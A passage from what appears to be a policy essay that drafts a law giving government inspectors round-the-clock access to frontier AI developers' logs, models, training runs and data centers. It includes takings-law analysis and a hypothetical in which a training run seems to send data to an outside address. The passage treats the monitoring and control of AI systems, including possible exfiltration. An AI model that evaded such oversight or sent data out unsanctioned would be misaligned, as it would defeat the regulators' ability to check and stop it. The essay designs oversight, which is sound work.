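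The Supreme Court has reached different results in two takings cases. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) concerned a pesticide maker that had to submit secret test data to register its products. The Court held that trade secrets were property, but that a company could not claim a taking if it knew the terms when it submitted the data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the Court refused to extend this to raisin growers, noting that raisins are a healthy snack and not a dangerous pesticide. A court that accepted Congress's evidence of catastrophic risk would probably treat frontier models like pesticides. A developer that had trained its models before the law existed would have a stronger claim.

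The office is the easiest problem to solve, and the draft does so by having the Agency pay fair rent. Even at $100 a square foot, a 250-square-foot room would cost $25,000 a year, which is too little to risk a lawsuit over.

A serious leak of trade secrets could cost the government far more. *Monsanto* also held that the government could owe compensation if it disclosed data after promising to keep it secret, and the draft makes that promise. It is fair for the government to bear this risk, since that gives the Agency a strong reason to protect what its inspectors learn.

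### A request at 2 a.m.

Suppose a resident inspector at a developer in San Francisco is reading logs at 2 a.m. A training run in a rented data center in Texas appears to be sending data to an outside address, and she wants to see the run.

The inspector starts by opening the run from her own account, which shows its logs, the monitoring alerts and the agents' chains of thought. She needs nobody's permission to do this. The company that owns the data center is not involved, because the run belongs to the developer.

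She then telephones the engineer on call, who can explain that the address belongs to an approved software supplier. If he does not answer, the draft gives her no grounds for complaint, but she can carry on without him. She may also want to test the latest saved version of the model, which she can do at once if the developer's own monitoring staff could. If the test requires handling the weights, the developer has a day to provide a secured machine and an employee to sit with her.

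To see whether the machines are physically connected to the internet, she asks a colleague in Texas to visit the data center. The guard there must let him in once he has shown identification and met the site's safety rules. The data center's owner must open the hall that holds the developer's machines, but not the other customers' halls, and a guard may escort him past them. The developer cannot make him wait for one of its managers.

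Suppose the guard refuses entry because nobody told him about inspectors. The developer is responsible for ensuring access, so the inspector calls its security desk, which must have the door opened. An hour's delay caused by a confused guard would deserve a written notice at most.

Suppose instead that the developer shuts off her account and says the run is secret. The developer must preserve the logs and saved versions of the model. It has until 2 a.m. on Friday to ask a federal court for a ruling, and the court has three days to decide. If the developer does nothing, the Agency may stop the run early on Friday. If it goes to court at the last moment and loses, the Agency may stop the run by Monday morning. The rest of the company's work continues. The run can resume once she has seen it.

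The run could do harm over that weekend, and the draft does not prevent it. If the logs she had already copied suggested an imminent danger, the government would need an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Without one, it could only ask a judge to act sooner.

### The full draft

> (a) A covered developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models and, with its affiliates, has spent over $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must register with the Agency. This section binds it whether or not it registers.
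>
> (b) The developer must let the Agency's authorized representatives inspect its records, work messages, premises, models, training runs and internal use of models, as necessary to assess risks of catastrophic harm or investigate safety incidents. Privileged material is exempt. The developer must keep logs for one year.
>
> (c) The developer must secure the same access wherever a contractor trains, runs or stores its models.
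>
> (d) Inspectors have immediate, unescorted access at any hour. Their access must match the broadest that any employee has for assessing, monitoring or stopping models. They may test any model. They may examine weights only on the developer's machines, with an employee present, and may not copy them. The developer must allow this examination within a day of a request.
>
> (e) The developer must provide inspectors with a private office at fair rent, and with accounts and copies of logs that they can search unobserved.
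>
> (f) Inspectors must follow employees' security rules and keep trade secrets confidential. They may take notes.
>
> (g) The developer must ensure that its workers do not disclose an inspector's presence or searches, and must not design AI systems to detect or report them.
>
> (h) Inspectors may speak privately with any worker. The developer must not retaliate.
>
> (i) A developer that refuses a request must preserve what the inspector requested. It has 24 hours to ask a federal court for a ruling, which the court must issue within three days. If the developer does not ask, or loses, the Agency may halt the activity concerned until the inspection occurs and fine the developer up to $1 million a day.
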